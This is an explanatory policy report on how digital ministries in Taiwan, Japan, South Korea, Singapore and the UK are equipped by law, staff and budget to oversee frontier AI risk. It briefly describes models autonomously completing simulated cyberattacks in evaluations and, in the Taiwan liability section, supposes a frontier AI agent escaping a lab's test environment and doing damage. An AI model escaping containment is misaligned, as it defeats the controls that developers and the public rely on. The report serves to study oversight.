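# What digital ministries have done about frontier AI risk

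## What digital ministries are and how to judge oversight of frontier AI

A digital ministry is a ministry or cabinet-level agency mainly responsible for digital government, digital industry, or both. Digital government covers the computer systems, identity numbers and online forms through which a state deals with its residents. Digital industry covers the firms that write software, run networks or sell services online. Japan opened its Digital Agency in September 2021, and Taiwan its Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) in August 2022. The Diplomat's *Hopes and Concerns for Taiwan’s New Ministry of Digital Affairs* (2022) describes both as part of an East Asian trend toward single agencies with broad digital responsibilities, as governments tried to stay competitive after the pandemic.

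Within a few years of those openings, AI developers had models that could carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Someone in government has to be able to examine such models. A digital ministry is an obvious candidate, since it employs engineers and has a seat in cabinet. How well suited it is depends on its powers and staff, and the founders of these ministries chose both for other work.

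### Why Japan and Taiwan founded their ministries

Japan created its Digital Agency in response to problems during the pandemic. In 2020, residents who applied for emergency cash faced complicated procedures and long waits, which the Government of Japan (2021) attributed to unfriendly systems and poorly linked data. According to the Digital Agency's short history of its creation, online procedures malfunctioned, and central and local governments kept their records in separate systems that did not match. On September 23, 2020, Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide told ministers that a new agency would be the way to break down the barriers between their departments, according to *社会全体で進むデジタル化*, slides on digitalization from the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism.

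Three months later the cabinet adopted its basic policy for the reform, the Government of Japan's *デジタル社会の実現に向けた改革の基本方針* (2020). It set out seven areas of work for the future agency:

- the national government's information systems
- shared systems for local governments
- My Number, the personal identification number
- digitalization of businesses and of fields such as medicine and education
- use of data
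- cybersecurity
- recruitment of digital specialists

National information systems cost about 800 billion yen in fiscal 2020. The cabinet wanted to route that spending through the agency, starting with roughly 300 billion yen in fiscal 2021.

These documents do not address frontier AI. The main provisions of the Government of Japan's *Act on the Establishment of the Digital Agency* (2021) do not mention AI. Article 4 gives the agency a long list of duties, including work on electronic signatures, bank accounts for benefit payments, data standards and the management of government systems. The Act also excludes promoting the most important cybersecurity policies from the agency's coordinating role. The cabinet's 2020 policy treats AI as a technology for officials to use. Under that policy, AI should free staff to provide better public services, and the government should combine its use with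 transparency.

A companion law, the Government of Japan's *Basic Act on Forming a Digital Society* (2021, as amended to 2024), comes somewhat closer. It lists AI beside cloud computing and internet-connected devices as a means of handling large amounts of data. Article 10 requires that the use of information technology not harm individual rights or national security, and Article 33 calls for measures on cybersecurity and computer crime. This wording could be read to cover severe AI risks, but nobody was required to read it that way, and neither article gives the Digital Agency a duty to examine AI models.

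Taiwan took longer than Japan to set up its ministry and gave more weight to security. President Tsai Ing-wen announced the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) in her inauguration speech of May 20, 2020. The legislature passed the founding acts on December 28, 2021, and the ministry opened on August 27, 2022, according to MODA's *History*. The aim was partly to consolidate related services, which MODA took over from five bodies. The Taipei Times (2022) listed these as the communications regulator, the economic and transport ministries, the National Development Council and the cabinet's cybersecurity department. Academics told the newspaper that they hoped for a "moat" against cyberattacks as tension across the Taiwan Strait rose. At the opening, the first minister, Audrey Tang, called resilience the core mission, according to the ministry.

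Article 1 of the Organization Act, in the translation of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2022), gives MODA three purposes: to develop the telecommunication, information, cybersecurity, internet and communication industries, to coordinate digital governance and infrastructure, and to help public and private bodies go digital. Article 2 lists ten tasks, none of which mentions AI. The Chinese original in the Office of the President's *數位發展部組織法* (2022) confirms this.

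MODA has two subordinate administrations, one for cybersecurity and one for digital industries. The separate act for the digital industries body does mention AI, and includes "guidance and incentives" for innovation in AI, big data and the platform economy (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2022). So Taiwan's legislators did consider AI in 2021, as an industry to promote.

Tang similarly called MODA the "acceleration pedal" and the National Communications Commission, the older regulator, the "brakes", The Diplomat reported. Tang also said that privacy and other regulatory affairs would lie outside MODA's work. These remarks did not define MODA's legal powers. The Organization Act lets MODA draft laws and supervise cybersecurity rules, and there was no official explanation of the division of labor at the time. But the remarks are good evidence of how Tang, the first minister, saw the job.

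This is weak evidence of either foresight or neglect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after MODA opened, and hardly any government had planned for frontier AI before then. Both founding laws also allow for new duties. MODA may take up "other matters pertaining to digital development", and later laws may assign new work to the Digital Agency.

AI has since become central to both bodies, within the roles their founders set. When Lin Yi-jing became Taiwan's digital minister in September 2025, promoting the AI industry was listed first among four priorities, ahead of cybersecurity, action against fraud, and digital government, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *New Minister of Digital Affairs Lin Yi-jing Takes Office* (2025). The same four head the ministry's *數位發展部業務概況報告* (2026), its April 2026 report to the legislature. In Japan, about 180,000 officials are due to have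 access to generative AI during fiscal 2026 through a service that the Digital Agency runs, according to its *Government AI GENAI*. Promoting industry and giving officials better office tools are both reasonable work for a digital ministry, but neither amounts to checking what a developer's most advanced model can do. Japan's 2025 AI law created a separate body, an AI strategic headquarters, to steer AI policy as a whole, according to the text from the Government of Japan.

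### Three kinds of digital ministry

Japan's Digital Agency is a delivery body, meaning that it builds government systems, runs them, or directs how other ministries do so. It counts as a digital ministry because it ranks "on par with ministries" and the prime minister heads it (Digital Agency, 2024). The agency manages more than 1,000 government systems with a combined budget of over 500 billion yen. Under Article 8 of the Government of Japan's act establishing the agency, the digital minister may send recommendations to other ministries, which must "fully respect" them and may have to report back on what they did. The act gives the minister no comparable power over private companies, and Article 7 bars the agency from imposing obligations on citizens by its own orders unless another law allows it. A body like this can influence AI developers as a large customer, but it has little power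 over those that do not sell to the government.

MODA puts digital industry, telecommunications, cybersecurity and digital government under one minister. That is a better starting point for oversight in one respect, since many of the skills needed to judge an AI model's hacking ability are ordinary cybersecurity skills, and MODA has an administration that audits security and protects communications infrastructure (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2022). But the minister who would have to act on bad news about an AI product also has the job of helping AI firms grow. Such conflicts are common in government, but they are a reason to look at what a ministry has done as well as how it is organized.

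South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom each place digital policy in a ministry with a wider remit. In South Korea this is the Ministry of Science and ICT. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information also handles public communication, and the United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also handles research funding.

Whether these three belong in the class is open to dispute, but governments treat them as members in practice. MODA reported that it joined South Korea's science ministry and the other delegations in a common declaration at the 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific digital and AI ministers. In its *Smart Government Digital Development and Enhancement Plan* (2026), MODA also chose Singapore, South Korea and Japan as the countries to learn from because it considered their circumstances similar to Taiwan's. The argument against membership is that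 science policy is a large portfolio in South Korea and the UK, and a ministry that manages laboratories and research grants may build AI expertise for reasons unrelated to digital government.

The dispute matters because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, sits inside the British science department. The institute's work counts as the work of a digital ministry only if that department is classified as one rather than as a science ministry. Any verdict on digital ministries therefore has to hold whether or not these three countries are included. Japan and Taiwan are clearer cases, although Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is separate from its Digital Agency.

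### Frontier models and the tests that matter

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary, so a ministry that learned to test it has to learn how to test newer ones. Frontier AI risk means severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over AI systems. Developers work with similar lists. For example, OpenAI tracks biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, along with the ability of AI to improve itself.

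One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human involvement. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level.

This definition excludes many AI harms that hurt people now, including fraud, privacy breaches and biased decisions in public offices. MODA has made fraud one of its four priorities, but a state can be good at catching scam advertisements without knowing whether a new model could take down a power company's network.

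An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do, or help with, something severely harmful. For AISI's cyber ranges, for example, experts build a simulated network of vulnerable computers, arranged so that an attacker has to get through one stage to reach the next. The model starts at the point of first access and has to complete the attack by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI said the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that finishes a range can therefore plan and carry out a long attack on a poorly guarded network, but a harder test is needed to measure its chances against a well-guarded one.

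A test of language skill, by contrast, might give a model a news story in traditional Chinese characters, ask for a summary, and check whether the model writes 軟體, the Taiwanese word for software, or 軟件, the mainland Chinese one. A government can have good reason to care about this. Taiwan is pursuing what officials call sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power that the state or its firms control, often fitted to the local language and culture. Language tests show whether such an effort is working. In December 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a library of Taiwanese training text, which by the following April held more than 1.1 billion tokens, the word fragments from which language models learn.

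Language tests cannot stand in for dangerous-capability tests. A model may write flawless Taiwanese Mandarin and be useless at hacking, or the reverse, so its language score doesn't show how well it can hack. A teacher or an editor can mark a summary, but a cyber range needs testers who know how to break into networks. A high language score is a reason to buy the model, while a high cyber-range score is a reason to ask what safeguards the developer has, and perhaps to delay the release. A low score on a dangerous-capability test may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. When a body such as Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center (AIEC), which works under MODA's guidance, publishes a test result, readers first need to know which kind of test it was.

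### Five elements of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a state's ability to find out what frontier models can do and to act on what it finds. It has five elements, and each leaves evidence that an outsider can look for.

| Element | What it gives the state | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Authority over developers | A clause that lets an official demand information or a test, or stop a release |
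| Expert staff | People who can design and run tests | Filled posts for specialists in testing advanced models |
| Money and computing power | The means to run tests at scale | A budget line for model testing, or processors set aside for it |
| Access to models | Something to test, in time | An agreement on pre-release access, which lets officials test a model before the public can use it |
| Ability to act on results | Consequences | A recorded case in which a developer fixed, delayed or withdrew a model after an official finding |

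Each of these signs can be confused with something that is not oversight of frontier AI. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) may hire up to 100 contract specialists under Article 7 of its founding act, but the article covers digital technology in general, so all of them could be experts in satellite links. MODA also owns a pool of 40 advanced AI processors. It lends them to Taiwanese software companies to build products, so the pool counts as industrial support unless officials also test models on it. Japan's digital minister has a legal power to make recommendations, but they go to other ministries rather than to AI developers.

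The elements can partly replace one another. A developer may share a model voluntarily, which gives officials access without a legal power to demand it, but the developer can later withdraw that access. Staff who understand the models are harder to replace. Without them, even an agency with strong powers would have to rely on the developer's account of its own test results. The office that tests models need not have the authority to act, provided that its testers can reach someone who does, such as a cybersecurity agency or a minister, before the release date.

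Several kinds of evidence bear on these elements. A law shows what a ministry may do. The Taiwanese act permits MODA to hire those hundred specialists, but it doesn't show whether MODA hired any of them. A budget shows a government's priorities. The 300 billion yen that Japan's cabinet planned for the Digital Agency's first budget is a fair measure of how much the cabinet cared about government computer systems. A published test shows what was done in practice, because somebody had to obtain a model, run it and record the results. Missing publications are weaker evidence of inaction, since a government has good reason to keep a finding about biological weapons secret. Conduct during a real incident comes closest to showing whether a state can act, though incidents are few and officials choose what to disclose about them. None of this evidence can settle whether the ministry itself made the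 difference. A rich country with many AI researchers might have built a good testing body anyway, and the only way to check is to look at states that have no digital ministry or created one late.

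## What the laws allow the ministries to do

South Korea is the only one of the five main states whose AI law lets a ministry demand safety information from the developer of a frontier model. The AI laws in Taiwan and Japan are addressed mostly to government, and Singapore and the United Kingdom have no general AI law. No official in any of the five can order a developer to submit a model for testing before its release.

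| State | Who leads on AI | Power to compel a frontier developer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | National Science and Technology Council, with a strategy committee under the premier | None in the AI law | None |
| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister, staffed by the Cabinet Office | None; officials may investigate, advise and ask for cooperation | None |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk-management results from developers above a compute threshold; documents and inspections in an investigation | Up to 30 million won, with no fines before January 2027 at the earliest |
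| Singapore | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | None | None |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | None |

Other laws, such as those against fraud and leaking personal data, still apply when somebody uses AI to break them. Within a year and a half, Taiwan's legislature gave the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) strong powers over fraudulent advertising but almost none over AI developers.

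### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Twenty-one legislators proposed Taiwan's first AI bill in May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), an article on the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act by Chang Chung-hsin, a former official of Taiwan's intellectual property office. The cabinet began its own draft only in 2024 and assigned it to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body for research policy. The council published a draft on July 15, 2024, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, and sent it to the cabinet that October.

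On February 26, 2025, the cabinet moved the bill to MODA. Chang says it did so because AI raised questions of national security and citizens' rights, and because MODA already handled AI risk management and data governance. The cabinet also wanted MODA to interpret the law once it passed. So at that point the government saw its digital ministry as the right body to handle AI risk, which is some evidence that having such a ministry makes a difference.

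The cabinet approved MODA's version on August 28, 2025. It named no central authority, which Chang describes as normal for a basic law, a law that sets principles and leaves enforceable rules to later legislation. But according to *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a summary of the draft by the law firm TIPLO, ministries applying the law were to consult the "central digital authority", MODA, on how to fill gaps in existing rules.

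Chuang and Kuo report in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations* that legislators submitted as many as 14 alternative versions of the bill. The legislators insisted on naming the NSTC as the central authority. They also wanted a national strategy committee, which the cabinet thought unnecessary because existing meetings between ministries could deal with an emergency. In committee, MODA and the NSTC both advised against some of the clauses, but the opposition parties had a majority and kept them.

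The legislature passed the act on December 23, 2025, and it took effect on January 14, 2026. Article 2 of the final text, the Office of the President's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), makes the NSTC the central authority, and Article 18 makes it the body that ministries consult about gaps in the law. MODA had steered the bill for most of a year, but the act gives it a smaller role than its own draft would have.

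MODA kept three tasks. Under Article 16 it writes a risk framework and helps other regulators base their rules on it. Under Article 5 it provides or recommends tools for evaluating AI, and sector regulators consult it on which products are high-risk and need a warning label. The framework, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), came out on July 7 and leaves each regulator to act under its own laws. MODA had publicly aimed to publish it in the first quarter, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

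The act has no article that lets officials demand information from a developer, test a model or stop a release, and it has no penalty clause. Chang reads the act as binding only the government. Baker McKenzie similarly found that it places no immediate operational obligations on private companies.

The strongest wording is about prevention. Article 5 directs the government to keep AI applications from harming people's lives or national security, among other things. Under Article 16, regulators should also restrict or ban harmful applications "in accordance with law", which means each regulator has to rely on the statutes it already has. A health regulator that finds a dangerous diagnostic program can use medical device law. But a general-purpose model that can plan a cyberattack belongs to no particular sector, so it is unclear which regulator could restrict it or under which law.

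Two other articles favor developers. Article 11 directs officials to prioritize new technology and services when laws conflict, provided that they respect the act's general principles. Chang doubts that this can work as written, because a basic law does not override more specific statutes. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI, but exempts research and development before practical use. The exemption ends when a developer tests a system in a real environment or offers a product based on it. Whoever writes the liability rules will have to decide whether it counts as a real-world test if a frontier AI agent escapes a laboratory's own test environment and does damage.

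The strategy committee is the act's only provision for a crisis. The premier chairs it, and it must meet at least once a year, with an extra meeting after a sudden or major event. Premier Cho Jung-tai announced on May 21, 2026 that the cabinet would set it up, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). The committee can bring agencies together quickly, which helps when responsibility is spread this widely, but the act gives it no authority over companies.

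Cho told ministries to write rules and industry guidelines for AI in their own fields by January 2028, and to amend existing laws where necessary. MODA is responsible for the digital industries, so it could propose duties for software developers as part of this work. Any new obligation on private firms would probably need another act of the legislature, because the AI Basic Act provides no basis for fines.

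MODA's cybersecurity law allows the state to keep some AI products out of some workplaces. Amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act that took effect on December 1, 2025 bar public bodies from installing or using products that endanger national cybersecurity, including mainland Chinese brands, according to the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature. Sector regulators may extend the limits to certain bodies outside government. These limits apply only to users, so a developer whose model the government bans from its offices can still sell it elsewhere and does not have to show anyone its safety tests.

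### MODA's powers over fraudulent advertising

In July 2024, the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which put MODA in charge of online advertising platforms. By then, scam advertisements on social media had become a widespread public complaint. Telecom and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide from another law firm, Winkler Partners.

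It works by designation. MODA sets a size threshold and publishes a list of the platforms that meet it. A foreign company on the list without an office in Taiwan has to appoint a local representative to receive legal documents. Listed companies must:

- verify who places and pays for each advertisement, and disclose it
- adopt a fraud prevention plan and publish a transparency report every year
- remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice
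- give police the data they request in an investigation within three days

Fines start at NT$200,000 and normally go up to NT$10 million, and MODA can repeat them until the company complies. Fines for serious violations are higher. The Taipei Times reported a maximum of NT$25 million (about US$780,000) for platforms that leave fraudulent advertisements up. The government can also slow traffic to a platform, suspend its domain name or block access to it.

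By 2026 the list covered seven platforms belonging to Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. So far only Meta has had to pay a fine. MODA announced the first fine, for NT$1 million, on May 22, 2025, because Facebook had twice failed to disclose who was behind an advertisement, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. On June 30 MODA fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 similar cases, according to Focus Taiwan. In August it fined the company a further NT$2.5 million for removing some fraudulent advertisements too late.

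The three announced fines add up to NT$18.5 million, the total MODA gave the legislature for 2025. MODA reported four fines, however. It probably counted either the May or the August fine as two, since each covered two cases.

The August case shows the procedure. Taipei's city government had reported 1,763 infractions on Facebook to Meta, and 77 of them involved advertisements that stayed up for more than 24 hours, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The city asked MODA to impose a fine. On July 30 MODA brought together prosecutors, police and city officials and let Meta state its position, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. Meta explained that the city's notices came on paper, so its staff had to type in long web addresses by hand and confused the number 1 with the letter l and the number 0 with the letter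 O.

MODA fined Meta anyway and gave it a month to fix its procedures. It then called in the three other companies and all the local governments to discuss electronic notices, and from September 1 local governments could report advertisements through MODA's online platform. MODA regulated competently here, since it heard the company, penalized it, and fixed the part of the problem that was the government's fault.

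MODA has been just as active with smaller firms, including the third-party payment companies it supervises. These companies handle money for online shops, and criminals can use them to move stolen funds. In 2025 MODA inspected 57 of them, revoked three registrations and fined ten companies a total of NT$2.83 million, according to its report to the legislature.

Before the first fine, the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau criticized MODA for doing nothing. Facebook had taken down more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, yet MODA had not penalized Meta, Taiwan News reported. Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister and now minister, replied that MODA had received no report on the matter from the Interior Ministry. MODA fined Meta soon afterwards, so the pressure may have helped.

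The effect of the fines is harder to determine. MODA reports that the number of high-risk investment advertisements found in its weekly scans has fallen from a peak of 77,484 to an average of 237. But the scans began in December 2023, before the act existed, and platforms have since had to verify advertisers as well.

### Is the ministry or the statute to blame?

In the same year, MODA fined one of the world's largest technology companies and took an AI bill without penalties through the cabinet. It is evidently willing to regulate, and Tang's description of it as an "acceleration pedal" was also out of date by then. The obvious difference between fraud and AI is that only the fraud statute gave MODA duties to enforce.

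The fraud law requires foreign platforms to appoint a local representative and lets the government block them. Taiwan could write the same clauses for AI developers, which counters the common argument that a small state should leave frontier AI alone because it cannot regulate companies based in California. Blocking would work less well for AI, though, because a scam advertisement has to reach people in Taiwan to hurt them, while a criminal in another country could use a model blocked in Taiwan to attack a Taiwanese hospital. A power to demand test results would be more useful than a power to block.

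But MODA is partly responsible for the statute's limits, because it helped write it. The ministry also promotes the AI industry, which gave it good reason to prefer a law that required little of AI companies. Chuang and Kuo note that one disputed point was whether a basic law should penalize developers or users at all. MODA's version imposed no such penalties.

The opposition majority, however, was strong enough to overrule the cabinet on who should lead AI policy, and it could have added duties for developers at the same time but did not. The cabinet and the legislature therefore both chose weak powers, and a bill from a different ministry might well have given powers that were just as weak.

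Fraud is also easier to oversee than frontier AI. Police officers and city officials find the advertisements, the company's deadline runs from when it receives the notice, and anyone can check a day later whether the page is still there. MODA mostly has to judge whether the company was late. To judge whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid, MODA would need people who can run the tests, and it would not be given a list of infractions to start from, as it was with the 1,763 in fraud. The fines are strong evidence that MODA uses clear powers when it has them, but only weak evidence that it could oversee frontier AI if the legislature gave it the authority.

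On balance, the statute is the first obstacle. It does not give MODA the right to see a model without the developer's consent, and more staff or better tests would not change that.

### Japan's law relies on cooperation

Japan put AI policy closer to the center of government than Taiwan did, but gave officials little more power over developers. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI law on May 28, 2025. The law created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet under the prime minister. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on policies that cut across ministries, does the staff work and prepares the national AI plan. The digital minister is a member of the headquarters, like every other minister.

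Articles 16 and 7 matter most for oversight. Article 16 directs the government to analyze cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights or interests. Officials can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Article 7 obliges businesses that develop or use AI products to cooperate with the government's measures. Together, the two articles let the Cabinet Office open an inquiry into a model and question the company that made it.

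A company that ignores the questions breaks its duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty for this. It also doesn't let officials search an office, order changes to a model or delay a release. The law applies mainly to harm that has already happened. Article 16 also covers general research into AI, so the government can study a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it, but only with the access the developer is willing to give.

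This approach may work better in Japan than it sounds. Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, in which officials make requests without legal force and companies usually comply because they will have to deal with the same officials again. An American AI developer with a sales office in Tokyo has fewer such dealings than a Japanese electronics maker, although it may still want government contracts. The approach is most likely to fail with developers that have a lot to lose by answering honestly, and those are the cases where it matters most.

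The Digital Agency works alongside this arrangement but does not run it. Besides buying AI products and writing a procurement guideline for other ministries, it has recently taken on a role in the debate on liability. A panel of 12 experts first met at the agency on November 24, 2026 to discuss who should pay when AI causes damage, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel belongs to a government council on AI and digital transformation and may report as early as June 2027.

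The panel's agenda covers modest problems, such as an AI agent that buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel room. Current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Liability could still matter for frontier AI, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a reason to test them more carefully, even if no official asks for the results. The panel's work could lead to binding rules for private developers, which the agency's founding act does not allow it to impose.

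### South Korea has the strongest powers and is slow to use them

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. Chang classes it with the European Union's AI Act as "hard law", because it has penalties, and puts Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom in the "soft law" group. The president chairs a national AI strategy committee, but the Ministry of Science and ICT administers and enforces the act.

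Article 32 is aimed at the most powerful models. It applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. The government's decree sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, with further criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, much as foreign platforms must under Taiwan's fraud law.

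If the ministry suspects a violation, Article 40 allows it to demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's premises and records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. These powers do not include access to models before release, so the ministry relies on what the company reports about its own testing.

South Korea can fine a company up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) for defying a corrective order. A company that fails to submit the results required under Article 32 can be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it defies the order. By comparison, Taiwan's first fine on Meta, for two advertisements, was more than US$33,000. No frontier developer would change a release date to avoid a US$20,000 fine, so the South Korean law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government and avoid bad publicity.

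The threshold is another weakness. Officials acknowledged when the act took effect that no model in the world yet met the standard for Article 32. A threshold based on training computation also becomes less useful as developers learn to get more from the same computing power, because a model can then reach the frontier while staying below it. The ministry can revise the criteria, and it will need to if it wants to receive any reports.

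The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to limit investigations in that period to exceptional cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The earliest date for a fine is therefore January 22, 2027. The ministry has spent the first year on guidance and consultation, so how it would treat a developer that refused to cooperate has not really been tested.

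South Korea's case supports the view that the statute matters most, since a ministry that also promotes the technology industry got real investigative powers once legislators granted them. It also gives some support to the worry that such a ministry can hold strong powers and still be reluctant to use them. The long grace period came from that same ministry, which was anxious not to burden Korean AI companies competing with American and Chinese ones. However, grace periods are common for new laws, and a single year is too little to judge the ministry by.

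### Singapore and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary arrangements

Singapore has chosen not to pass a general AI law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agency under its digital ministry, publishes voluntary governance frameworks instead. It released a model framework in 2019 and later added versions for generative AI and AI agents. The frameworks advise companies on matters such as testing, human supervision and incident reporting.

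This choice is specific to AI and does not reflect a general reluctance to regulate technology companies. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities give binding orders to online platforms. In September 2025 the police used it to order Meta to take stronger measures against impersonation scams on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million. So Singapore and Taiwan both use enforcement against scams but rely on guidance for advanced AI. In Singapore the police used the power, which suggests that it makes little difference whether a digital ministry is in charge.

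The United Kingdom has no AI statute either, although it came closer to promising one. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and financial services, and asked them to apply a common set of principles. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim more cautiously. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced such a bill.

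As a result, the AI Security Institute has no legal right to see a model. Developers provide their models voluntarily, and the institute cannot make them delay a release or fix the problems its tests find. The institute's defenders argue that a company may share more with testers who cannot fine it, and that a statute could tie the institute to methods that go out of date within a year. Those are good reasons to keep testing separate from enforcement, but weaker reasons for having no rules at all, because companies can withdraw access just when the government most needs it.

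## Staff, budgets and computing power

A government needs people who can test AI models to make much use of a developer's voluntary offer of one. Taiwan plans to spend NT$100 million (about US$3.1 million) on AI evaluation in 2027. That amount is less than 1% of its digital ministry's budget, and all of it will go to outside contractors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 25 times that amount in 2025 and over 100 technical staff of its own. The institutes in Japan and South Korea are much smaller, with staff in the tens.

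A ministry's total budget is a poor guide to its testing capacity, because digital ministries spend most of their money on networks, government systems and support for companies.

| Body | People | Money | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODA, Taiwan | 638 posts | NT$12.09 billion for 2027 | Planned; 560 civil servants and 78 contract staff |
| MODA's AI evaluation program | No separate count of posts | NT$100 million for 2027 | Planned; contractors do the work |
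| Digital Agency, Japan | More than 1,000 in 2024 | Nearly 500 billion yen for fiscal 2024 | Actual staff, including part-time specialists from companies; planned budget |
| J-AISI, Japan | About 30 in late 2025 | Shared among its member bodies | Actual staff, many of them on loan |
| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | About 30 by the end of 2025 | Part of a larger research institute | Planned; research institute employees |
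| AI Safety Institute, Singapore | University researchers | S$50 million from 2022 | Planned; covers a wider research center |
| AISI, United Kingdom | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Actual staff, many on fixed terms; planned budget |

### Where MODA's money goes

MODA (數位發展部) plans to spend NT$12.09 billion (roughly US$380 million) in 2027, 16% more than its 2026 budget, according to its budget statement, *116年度施政及預算重點說明*. Nearly half of the increase is mainly for a new government network of low-orbit communication satellites. Comparing the 2027 budget with MODA's actual 2025 spending of NT$5.61 billion exaggerates its growth, because a special infrastructure budget also paid for some of its programs in 2025.

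The ministry proper has 293 of the 638 posts, the cybersecurity administration has 176 and the digital industries administration has 169. These are posts that the Ministry of Digital Affairs has money to fill, so the number of staff may be lower. According to its accounts, the ministry proper spent NT$349.8 million on personnel from January to November 2025, about 6% less than it had set aside for those months, which suggests that some posts were vacant. At the average cost of a post in the 2027 budget, the difference would pay for about 17 people, though some of it may be due to new staff starting on lower pay.

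Personnel costs make up 7% of MODA's 2027 budget. Most of the rest goes to companies, research institutes and telecom operators. The digital industries administration, which is responsible for AI evaluation, has more than half of the budget and plans to spend over 80% of its share on commissioned work, so its officials are more likely to manage contracts than to write tests. The commissioned work comes to almost NT$32 million for each of the administration's 169 posts, including those in personnel and accounting.

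### What MODA spends on testing AI

The evaluation money is part of a wider program that uses Taiwan's strength in chips to develop other industries. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' budget for the digital industries administration lists three main tasks for the program in 2027. Contractors will develop evaluation methods for new fields of application, maintain the existing methods and question banks for language and image models, and study foreign standards with testing bodies such as France's LNE and UL in the United States. They will also test products that Taiwanese companies submit.

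The program's stated purpose is to help companies check that their products are accurate and reliable, so they can improve them and meet international rules. By the end of 2027, MODA wants to have four Taiwanese evaluation methods in use and 15 product evaluations completed. The program's description includes nothing about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so it would be wrong to count the NT$100 million as spending on dangerous-capability evaluations.

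MODA plans to spend more on some other items in the same budget than on AI evaluation, including NT$458 million on its systems for reporting online fraud and building digital trust, and NT$800 million on three-dimensional digital models of real places. A project to collect and sell baseball data will receive NT$46 million, almost half as much as AI evaluation.

A separate part of MODA works on AI governance. It plans to spend NT$19 million on AI risk management and NT$15 million on a plan for digital policy and AI governance. It has also added about NT$33 million, mainly to coordinate AI legislation across government. This money could pay for the lawyers and policy staff who help other regulators apply MODA's risk framework. These staff need evidence about what models can do, but their budget does not pay anyone to produce it.

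Taiwan's closest equivalent to a team that could test a frontier model's hacking ability works in cybersecurity. In 2025 the cybersecurity administration ran attack exercises against 71 of the most sensitive public bodies and found 442 potential weaknesses, according to MODA's budget statement. The administration also funds the National Institute of Cyber Security, whose employees are not among the 638. MODA told the legislature in April 2026 that the institute had set up a team in 2025 to test the defenses of critical infrastructure and was designing a practice range where people can rehearse attacks on industrial systems.

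These specialists already know how to break into networks, which is the scarcer of the two skills a cyber evaluation needs. They could learn the other, getting the best performance out of an AI model, from published methods or another country's institute. MODA could therefore assemble a small cyber evaluation team faster than its AI budget suggests. But it would have to move people between administrations, and its tasks for 2027 do not include this.

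### Resources in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's Digital Agency has far more money than MODA, but most of its fiscal 2024 budget of nearly 500 billion yen was for other ministries' computer systems. The agency opened in 2021 with about 600 people and had more than 1,000 by 2024, well over a third of them from the private sector.

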